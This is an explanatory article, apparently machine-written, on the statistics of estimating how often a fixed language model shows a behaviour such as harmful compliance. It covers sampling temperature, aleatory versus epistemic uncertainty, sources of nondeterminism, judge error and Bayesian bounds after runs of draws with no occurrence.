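# Sampling randomness and evaluator ignorance in judging a fixed language model

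## Sampling randomness and the evaluator's ignorance

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which developers usually freeze before they release the model. Even with frozen weights, a model often gives different replies to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. Anyone who wants to know how often a model does something, such as helping with a dangerous request, therefore has to work with probabilities.

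An evaluator who has seen a few of a model's replies does not know what the next reply will be, or the probabilities it will be sampled from. These two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires some detail about how the model generates text.

### How fixed weights produce varying text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with fixed weights as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and applies the function again to the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

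The probabilities come from scores. For each token i in the vocabulary the model computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets and which is not part of the weights.

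Suppose a model has only two candidates for the next token, "Sorry" with a score of 1 and "Sure" with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the probability of "Sorry" is e / (e + 1), or 0.731, which leaves 0.269 for "Sure". At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles the gap between them, and the probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119. The model's weights and original scores are the same in both cases.

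As the temperature T approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability, and practitioners call this limit greedy decoding. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) treats T = 1 as the distribution the model learned and notes that higher values flatten it. Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total and discards the rest, so a token outside that set cannot appear at that step.

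A model's fixed weights, the prompt and the decoding settings together determine the probability of every possible output. These probabilities form the output distribution, and a draw is one output sampled from it.

### The probability of a behaviour

An evaluator usually cares about a behaviour that many different outputs could show, such as complying with a harmful request, rather than about one exact string. The judge is the person, program or other model that decides whether a given output shows the behaviour. The event probability, p, is the total probability under the output distribution of all the outputs that the judge would count as showing the behaviour.

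The two-token example extends to a complete but very small case, in which every output has two tokens and the second is either "yes" (the model complies) or "no" (it refuses). After "Sorry", the model gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of 0. After "Sure", it gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it.

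| Output | Complies? | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry, no | no | 0.644 | 0.865 |
| Sorry, yes | yes | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Sure, yes | yes | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Sure, no | no | 0.072 | 0.014 |
| **p (sum of the "yes" outputs)** | | **0.284** | **0.121** |

So p is 0.284 at the first temperature and 0.121 at T = 0.5. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would lower the second figure to 0.105, because at T = 0.5 the token "no" alone has probability 0.982 after "Sorry", and the program would discard "yes" there. A reported value of p is therefore incomplete without the decoding settings.

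The same method applies to a real model. Nazeri and colleagues picture all possible outputs as a tree in which every branch is a token and every leaf is a finished output; p is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful leaves. The number of leaves is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, that is 10^500 leaves, too many for anyone to add up, even with access to the weights. The value of p is therefore fixed but unknown, like a very distant digit of π that nobody has calculated.

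*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point from the evaluator's side. An evaluator who could list the probability of every output, or draw outputs forever, would have no uncertainty about p. Since neither is possible, the evaluator estimates p from a finite number of draws. Calculating the probabilities of some outputs can also help. In the table, someone who had found only the output "Sure, yes" would already know that p at temperature 1 is at least 0.197, because other harmful outputs can only add to the sum.

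Decoding settings affect how much harmful output an evaluator sees. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt, they saw no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to trick them into complying. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1.0, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. The higher percentages are not harm rates, because a request with a p of only one in 5,000 would usually yield a harmful reply somewhere in 10,000 draws and would then count the same as a request that always yields one. The comparison does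 show that a single greedy reply can look harmless even when harmful replies have a nonzero probability at temperature 1.0.

### Two ways of being uncertain

Aleatory uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next draw that would remain if the evaluator knew p exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is the evaluator's uncertainty about p itself. More samples or better analysis can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

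Suppose an evaluator knows, from an enormous number of earlier draws, that model A shows a certain behaviour in half of its replies to a certain prompt. The evaluator then picks model B by tossing a coin between two unlabelled models, one that shows the behaviour on every draw and one that never does. The chance that the next reply shows the behaviour is one half for both A and B.

Describing the evaluator's beliefs about model B requires a probability for each possible value of p, not just that one number. The evaluator assigns one half to p = 1 and one half to p = 0. This is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. For model A, the second-order distribution assigns all the probability to p = 0.5. The mean of the second-order distribution is the predictive probability, the probability of the behaviour on the next draw. It is 0.5 for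 both models, although the evaluator knows p exactly for model A and knows only that it is either 0 or 1 for model B.

If B's first reply shows the behaviour, the evaluator can stop sampling, because the file must be the one with p = 1 and every later reply will show it too. With A, the chance that the second reply shows the behaviour is still one half, even if the first did.

Statisticians call the second-order distribution the prior before the evaluator takes the samples into account, and the posterior afterwards. For B, the prior is split evenly between 0 and 1, and after one draw the posterior puts all its weight on one of them. The predictive probability therefore moves from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. For A, the posterior is the same as the prior, however many draws follow.

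Greedy decoding produces situations like Model B's. If the program always takes the top-scoring token, the output distribution puts all its probability on one output, so p is either 0 or 1 and the only uncertainty left is the evaluator's ignorance. For example, someone who knows only the 1.6% figure from the greedy result for Llama-3.1-8B, and who picks one of the 313 requests at random, should assign probability 0.016 to p = 1 and 0.984 to p = 0. Running the request once shows whether p is 0 or 1.

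An evaluator learns much less from one run at temperature 1.0. Kher and colleagues point out that a single reply cannot show whether a model succeeds on a prompt 60% or 99% of the time, since success is the more likely outcome in both cases. In most evaluations, the success probability p lies between 0 and 1, the outcome varies between draws, and the evaluator has a rough idea of p that more draws would refine.

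### Where the terms come from, and whose uncertainty they describe

"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*). Writers on machine learning mostly prefer the spelling "aleatoric". The distinction is nearly as old as probability theory. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) traces the aleatory side to Pascal and Fermat's work on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, and the epistemic side to Pascal's wager on the existence of God, where the unknown is a fact that either holds or does not.

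Fox and Ulkumen also describe two urns. One holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. A draw from the first involves only aleatory uncertainty, while a draw from the second involves both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Model A corresponds to the first urn. A model that someone has only begun to test is more like the second, except that its output probabilities follow from weights the evaluator may well have.

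Much of the practical use of the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" has been in risk analysis. Earthquake engineers have used them widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an influential set of guidelines based on the distinction, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* says that handling the two kinds of uncertainty separately is fundamental to the method, and that users of a hazard estimate are supposed to see the epistemic part in full. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that the line between the two is clear only within a chosen model of analysis; for a language model under test, the natural starting point is to treat the sampling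 step as the random part.

Machine learning adopted these terms but usually applies them to a different party's uncertainty. In the standard introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the uncertainty belongs to the learning algorithm and concerns the world that its data come from. The paper contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure of both answers but can look up only the meaning of the word. Work on language models often follows this usage. For example, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) takes epistemic uncertainty to reflect how far the training data inform a model about a particular prediction.

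When someone evaluates a fixed model, the evaluator is the one who is uncertain, and the unknown is the model's output distribution. The same case can therefore be classified differently for the evaluator than for the model. For example, suppose a model answers "head" in half its draws and "tail" in the other half when a user asks what "kichwa" means. In the machine-learning sense, this uncertainty is epistemic, because more Swahili in the training data would remove it. For an evaluator who already knows that p for the answer "head" is 0.5, the uncertainty about the next reply is purely aleatory. Now suppose the same model always answers "heads" when a user asks for the result of a coin toss. A coin toss is the textbook example of aleatory uncertainty, but an evaluator who knows that the model always answers "heads" has no uncertainty about its reply.

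Confusing the two usages leads to mistakes because many published methods report a number labeled epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, classes the variation between sampling runs as a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. That is reasonable if the question is whether to trust the model's answer. But that variation doesn't show how well the evaluator knows p, which depends on the number of draws and on what else the evaluator knows. After 10,000 draws of the "kichwa" answer, the evaluator would know p to within about one percentage point, but the answer would be as unreliable as before.

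Even machine learning researchers disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty mean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues) argues that the common understanding wrongly ties a model's predictive uncertainty to the process that generated the data. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. Its leading example, a learner who has narrowed a probability down to either 0 or 1, has the same form as model B.

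One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining candidates for p disagree. It uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals one bit for an even yes-or-no chance. The school splits the entropy of the next outcome into the average entropy that would remain if one knew p and the expected reduction from learning p, which is the epistemic part. For model A, one bit would remain and the epistemic part is zero. For model B, the whole bit is epistemic, which is the most a yes-or-no outcome allows. Another school measures epistemic uncertainty by how many candidates remain. By that measure, the epistemic uncertainty about B is close to its minimum, because only two values of p are left. It would be greatest if every value between 0 and 1 were equally plausible.

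The two schools disagree about which single number to call epistemic uncertainty. Both start from the same second-order distribution, which puts probability one half on 0 and one half on 1, so an evaluator can report that distribution without choosing a definition. If the evaluator reports only that epistemic uncertainty is "low", a reader who assumes the other definition would mistakenly conclude that model B is well understood.

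## Stating exactly which probability is to be estimated

The event probability p describes a whole configuration, and a change to any part of it can change p. Angell and colleagues write it as a probability over the outputs x that a model may produce in a context c:

p(c) = Σₓ P(x | c) · h(x; c)

Here P is the output distribution, and h is 1 for outputs the judge counts and 0 for the rest. The context c is all the text given to the model before it answers, including much that the user didn't type.

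### What has to stay fixed

| Condition | How it affects p | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and version | Different weights give the same tokens different scores | Version name or file checksum, and the dates of sampling |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | It is part of c and shifts every later score | Full text |
| User prompt and earlier turns | They are also part of c | Full text |
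| Temperature and truncation | They reshape the token probabilities or cut some to zero | Values, or "provider's default" |
| Reasoning effort and length limit | The answer depends on the reasoning before it, and a short limit can cut a reply off before the behaviour appears | Both settings |
| Tools | Their results enter the context | List of tools and a log of results |
| Filters and fallback models | They can block a reply or replace it with another model's | Whether they were on |
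| Judge | It decides which outputs count | Version, instructions and cut-off |

Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewrites of a request changed p by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor predictor of p for its paraphrases.

Truncation can reduce p to zero. In exact arithmetic, the softmax formula gives every token a positive probability, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, so full sampling can produce any output within the length limit. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.85 removes some of these outputs from the two-token model in the previous section. At temperature 0.5, "Sorry" has probability 0.881 and passes the threshold alone, so the program discards "Sure". It also discards "yes" after "Sorry", as it did with the threshold of 0.9. The only output left is "Sorry, no", so p is 0, compared with 0.121 under full sampling.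 At temperature 1, the same threshold leaves p at 0.197. A long run of harmless replies under truncated sampling may mean only that the settings made harmful ones impossible.

When a model uses tools, the evaluator has to decide whether draws under the same condition must share the same tool results. Suppose a search tool returns one of two pages with equal probability, and the model complies with probability 0.20 after reading the first page and 0.02 after reading the second. If the evaluator runs a new search for every draw, p is 0.11. If the evaluator stores one search result and reuses it, p is either 0.20 or 0.02, depending on which page was stored. All three values are legitimate, but each is the probability of compliance under a different condition.

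Hosted products add conditions that are easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that does not mention "thinking" (reasoning that the model writes before its answer) runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who sends both models the same request therefore changes both the model and the thinking setting. Opus 5 also has classifiers that refuse some cybersecurity requests, and a customer can opt to rerun refused requests automatically on another model. With that option on, the replies come from two sets of weights, and p describes the combination.

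The judge's cut-off is also part of the definition. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would either raise p or leave it unchanged, since every reply already counted as harmful would still count.

### Two designs with different sources of chance

Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and sample the replies, so each of their probabilities describes how often one prompt leads to harm. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead draw prompts at random and use greedy decoding, which gives each prompt a single reply. Their probability is the chance of drawing a prompt whose reply shows the behaviour, and it includes no randomness from sampling replies.

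Their method, RareTrap, needs a reproducible distribution over prompts. It builds one using a second language model, the surrogate, which represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space. The program draws a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed map turns the vector into a sequence of points in that space. The program then replaces each point with the nearest token, joins the tokens into a text and sends it to the model under test. Eshra and colleagues looked for extremely long or repetitive replies. The event occurs when a reply's length or repetition score reaches a chosen threshold.

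Because severe cases are rare, RareTrap searches for them in stages. It draws a batch of prompts, keeps the fraction with the worst replies, and makes small random changes to those prompts to produce a new batch, rejecting any change that takes the reply back below the current cut-off. Then it raises the cut-off and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions. For example, if RareTrap keeps the worst tenth at each of two stages, and 30 of the 100 prompts in the last batch reach the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. But the later prompts are modified versions of a small number of earlier ones, so an evaluator cannot treat them as independent draws when calculating a margin of error.

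The two designs can give very different probabilities for the same model. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, and each has a 0.001 probability of producing a harmful reply at temperature 1. Greedy decoding might well return a harmless reply to all of them, in which case the probability in the RareTrap sense would be 0. If instead one prompt always led to a harmful reply and the other 999 never did, the probability would be 0.001 under either design, provided the evaluator averaged Angell and colleagues' figures over the prompts.

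Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. Token strings picked by a random map do not resemble what users type, and a different surrogate gives a different probability for the same model. The figures are more useful for comparing models under the same surrogate.

### Seeds and temperature-zero variation

A computer usually draws tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. In the two-token model at temperature 1, the program could draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "Sorry" if it is below 0.731, then use the same cut-off for "yes" after "Sure". A seed that produces 0.80 and then 0.50 leads to "Sure, yes". Anyone who has the seed, the weights and the settings can work out the reply with certainty before the program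 runs. The value of p is still 0.284, because p is the share of all possible pairs of random numbers that lead to "yes". Running the program 1,000 times with the same seed gives the same reply each time, so those runs count as one draw.

At temperature zero the program uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that it often does not. Researchers at the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

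The cause is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. A program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The model's scores therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is.

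Many engineers had blamed the variation on parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives the same result each time. When its researchers installed routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The routines were slower, and in a separate test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, an open program for running models.

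Greedy decoding is especially sensitive to these tiny shifts. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that the model could continue with "eggs" (probability 0.500) or "butter" (0.499). If rounding swaps the two figures, greedy decoding switches to "butter", and the rest of the text may differ too. Under sampling at temperature 1, the same swap changes the chance of "eggs" by only a tenth of a percentage point. So a single greedy run shows whether p is 0 or 1 only if the server's arithmetic is reproducible. On an ordinary server, a user may see the behaviour in only some greedy runs, at a rate that depends on other people's traffic. Eshra and colleagues treat each reply as fully determined by its prompt, which is an approximation for a hosted model.

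Joshi and colleagues object to making identical output the goal, because a single repeatable reply hides rare replies. Estimating p requires a stable output distribution, which they call distributional reproducibility. An evaluator who runs the model privately can have both repeatable output and a stable distribution by using reproducible arithmetic and a new seed for each draw. Each draw is then random in the relevant sense, and a colleague can still regenerate it exactly.

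### What evaluators can set on hosted models

Users of the leading hosted models have lost much of their control over sampling settings. Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either the temperature or the nucleus threshold, but not both. According to its migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if either is set to a value other than the default.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature, the nucleus threshold and requests for token probabilities unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so evaluators cannot set a temperature for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it, but evaluators who choose it test the model without its reasoning. The guide does not mention seeds. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI offered a seed setting for earlier models but promised only "mostly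 consistent" results.

An intermediary can hide the restriction. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as "ignored" for Claude 5 Sonnet in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An evaluator who requests temperature zero through OpenRouter would receive ordinary sampled replies and might report them as greedy.

The event probability in these cases is still well defined as the probability under the provider's default settings, which is probably the right one to estimate for someone who cares about ordinary users. But the evaluator cannot find out how p varies with temperature, and without token probabilities can estimate p only by counting replies.

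### Whether "aleatory" names a fact

The seed example shows that the same reply can be random for an evaluator and predictable for the server's operator. Engineers have long faced this difficulty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) propose the pragmatic criterion that an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. By this criterion, the sampling step is aleatory for an outside evaluator unless the provider shares the seeds.

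The US committee behind the 1997 earthquake guidelines accepted that the classification depends on the model. The National Academies review gives an example. An analyst can treat earthquakes near a site as random events at a constant rate, or as the product of particular faults whose number, position and stress are poorly known. The average hazard comes out about the same, but the fault model contains much more epistemic uncertainty. The committee itself called the division "somewhat arbitrary", and the reviewers found it ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. They added that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before the toss and after it, while the coin is still covered, although the uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic in between. (Whether decisions should then rest on the average hazard alone is a separate dispute.)

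Suppose an evaluator believes that a tenth of a language model's replies to a set of 100 requests are harmful. Under one description, every request has a 0.1 probability of producing a harmful reply on each draw. Under a more detailed one, ten of the requests always produce harmful replies and the others never do, but the evaluator doesn't know which ten. For a request picked at random, the chance that the first reply is harmful is 0.1 either way, but the uncertainty about that reply is all aleatory in the first description and all epistemic in the second.

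As with models A and B, the difference appears only when the evaluator sends the same request twice. The chance that both replies are harmful is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think the more important reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, and a modeller who misclassifies it may miss this dependence. Here the evaluator can find out which description is right by repeating some requests.

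Bickford Smith and colleagues object more generally that researchers want to talk about many different quantities, while the aleatory–epistemic vocabulary has terms for only two. They would start from a decision and the loss that follows from each action. Uncertainty is then the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action, and its reducible part is the amount by which more data would be expected to lower that loss. If the task is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, uncertainty is the variance, but other losses give other measures.

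Suppose releasing a model would cause an expected harm of 10 × p, withholding it would cause a loss of 1, and an evaluator is sure that p is either 0.3 or 0.5. The expected harm from release is then 3 or 5, so withholding is better in both cases. The evaluator has epistemic uncertainty about p, but drawing more samples to reduce it would not change the decision.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that the usual entropy calculation only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would leave, and that the estimate can be far off. For example, an evaluator who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely calculates an average remaining entropy of 0.72 bits, but if p is 0.001, unlimited draws would leave about 0.01 bits. So a figure labelled "aleatoric" can depend heavily on what the evaluator does not yet know.

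These criticisms have less force against p itself when the model is fixed. In most engineering, the probabilities that describe randomness are themselves estimates. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that engineers model the randomness of wind from limited records, so their description of it is partly epistemic. A language model's program, by contrast, calculates the token probabilities explicitly. The evaluator still makes a modelling choice about which conditions to fix and which to let vary. After that choice, p is a definite number, and anyone else who makes the same choice is estimating the same number.

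### Checking the draws

Most methods for estimating p assume that the draws are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no draw affects another and all come from the same output distribution. Evaluators can check for several common violations of this assumption.

Identical replies are the first thing to look for, because some systems store a reply and return it when the same prompt comes in again, which turns many apparent draws into one. Short refusals may repeat by chance, but two identical replies of several hundred words at temperature 1 are suspicious. Prompt caching, which reuses the model's calculations on the prompt, is much less of a problem because the program still draws a new reply. Thinking Machines Lab notes, however, that caching can slightly alter the arithmetic.

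Draws can also affect each other through shared context. If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, or one run leaves a file that the next can read, a refusal in one draw may make a refusal in the next more likely. Each draw should start from a new conversation with memory off and the tools reset. A simple test is to compare how often the behaviour occurs immediately after a draw that showed it with how often it occurs immediately after a draw that did not.

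If a model's version changes during testing, the draws do not all come from the same distribution. Joshi and colleagues warn that providers may silently replace a model while keeping its name. Dated names help, and OpenAI lists one for GPT-5.5 (gpt-5.5-2026-04-23). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots let users lock in a version, but lists only the undated name "gpt-6-astra". An undated name can still refer to a fixed version, since Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed identifier. If it is unclear whether the version is fixed, the evaluator can spread the draws for each prompt over the test period and compare results by date. If 20 of 1,000 draws show the behaviour in the first week and 50 of 1,000 in the second, the difference is more than three and a half times its standard error. Something has probably changed, so the pooled rate of 3.5% may not describe either week.

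A noisy judge can bias the estimate even when the draws themselves are sound. Let f be the probability that the judge flags a harmless reply and m the probability that it misses a harmful one. The rate of flagged replies is then

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With p = 0.001, f = 0.01 and m = 0.1, q is about 0.011, eleven times the true value p. More draws bring the evaluator's estimate closer to q rather than to p. Having a language-model judge rate the same reply five times doesn't add draws, although it can show how much the judge's verdicts vary.

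An evaluator who knows the error rates can calculate p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f). For rare behaviours, the result depends heavily on f. If the evaluator believes f is 0.009 when it is 0.01, the corrected estimate in this example is 0.0021, about twice the true value. Measuring f that precisely would take tens of thousands of replies already known to be harmless, so it often takes less work to have people check every reply the judge flags.

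## From repeated samples to a distribution over the probability

If an evaluator's draws for one prompt are independent and come from the same output distribution, they can be summarised by the number of draws, n, and the number that showed the behaviour, k. The order of the results adds no information about p. Bayes' rule combines k and n with a prior to give the posterior distribution over p.

### Updating on k occurrences in n draws

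For any candidate value of p, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k occurrences in n draws:

P(k | p) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k occurrences can fall among n draws. When k and n are fixed at the observed values and p varies, statisticians call the whole expression the likelihood. It is high for values of p that make the result unsurprising. For example, after 300 draws with no occurrences, the likelihood is (1 − p)^300, which is 0.74 at p = 0.001, 0.05 at p = 0.01 and 0.002 at p = 0.02.

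Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that its total probability is 1. The calculation is easy if the prior is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers. Multiplying by the likelihood just adds to the exponents:

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) × p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) = p^(a+k−1) · (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1)

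So a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior. C(n, k) doesn't depend on p, so it cancels in the rescaling. Kher and colleagues apply this update separately to each prompt in a benchmark. They note that the formula still works if the judge's verdicts are also random, but p then describes the model and the judge together.

The parameters a and b act like occurrences and non-occurrences that the evaluator counts before drawing any samples. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally likely. The mean of a Beta distribution is a / (a + b), so the posterior mean is (a + k) / (a + b + n). This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weights a + b and n. If 100 of 300 draws show the behaviour, a uniform prior moves the estimate only from 33.3% to 33.4%. The prior matters much more when k is zero or near zero.

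The variance of a Beta distribution with mean m is m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1), so the standard deviation of the posterior shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n. If the prior is uniform and half of the draws show the behaviour, the standard deviation is 0.139 after 10 draws, 0.049 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000, while the predictive probability is 0.5 in all three cases.

The variance of the next outcome (counted as 1 or 0) splits into an aleatory part and an epistemic part, in that order:

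m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E means the average over the second-order distribution. After 10 draws, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.231 and 0.019. After 10,000 draws, the total is still 0.25, but nearly all of it is in the first term.

### Three hundred draws without an occurrence

Suppose an evaluator sends one harmful request 300 times and the model refuses every time. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 301). Its mean is 1/302, or 0.33%, which is also the predictive probability of compliance on the next draw. The probability that p exceeds some value u is (1 − u)^301. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

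u = 1 − 0.05^(1/301) = 0.0099

Under this posterior, the evaluator is therefore 95% sure that p is below 0.99% but only 26% sure that it is below 0.1%.

An observed rate of zero is weak evidence that p is zero. A model with a p of 0.5% would produce 300 clean draws in a row 22% of the time. At the same p, the probability of 1,000 clean draws in a row is still about 0.0067, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026).

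When an event has not occurred in n cases, medical researchers have long used about 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, provided n is above 30. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the p at which n cases without the event would have a probability of 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to 3/n. For 300 draws the rule gives 1%, and the exact solution is 0.994%.

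Other confidence levels need a different number in place of 3, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose the level. For 99% confidence the number is 4.6, so 300 clean draws give a limit of about 1.5%.

Another common starting point is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. It gives a probability of 6.4% to values of p below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. Kher and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior for refusals because they weakly expected a model to refuse a given request either nearly always or nearly never. They used a uniform prior when comparing two models' answers, where they had no such expectation.

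After 300 clean draws, the Jeffreys prior becomes Beta(0.5, 300.5). The mean is 0.17%, half the uniform figure, and the 95% upper bound falls to 0.64%. All the bounds in this table are one-sided, with 5% of the probability above them:

| Method | Estimate of p | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact confidence bound | 0 (observed rate) | 0.99% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.17% | 0.64% |
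| Informative prior, Beta(1, 999) | 0.08% | 0.23% |

The last row is for an evaluator who expects a rate of about one in 1,000 from experience with similar models. This prior counts as 1,000 earlier draws, so it outweighs the 300 real ones. Anyone who reports the 0.23% bound needs to say where the prior came from.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* nevertheless argues for using such knowledge. The paper points out that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates, just as the uniform and Jeffreys means here differ by a factor of two. It also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can distort later calculations that use it. For example, an evaluator who needs the chance of compliance on the next draw triples the estimate by using the 0.99% bound instead of the 0.33% mean. Passing on the whole posterior is safer, particularly since a forecast for many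 future uses depends on more than the mean.

Evaluators can also measure the evidence in a clean run without a prior over every value of p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two candidate rates, one twice the other, and calculates how far a result shifts the odds between them. Kaur's trials are different prompts rather than repeated draws, but the arithmetic is the same for independent trials with a common rate. After 300 clean draws, the odds of p being 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of 4.5. The odds of 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.16, because a clean run was likely at either rate. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials for the first pair and about 4,600 for the second.

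By the same calculation, seeing one harmful reply can be reassuring. In 520 trials, an evaluator would expect about five harmful replies at a rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, seeing only one favours the lower rate by a factor of almost seven.

An evaluator who wants to claim that p is below 1% can plan the number of draws in advance. If passing requires no occurrences in 299 draws, a model with a p of 1% passes slightly less than 5% of the time. But this test also fails many models for which the claim is true. A model with a p of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, and one with a p of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time.

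### What a 95% bound means

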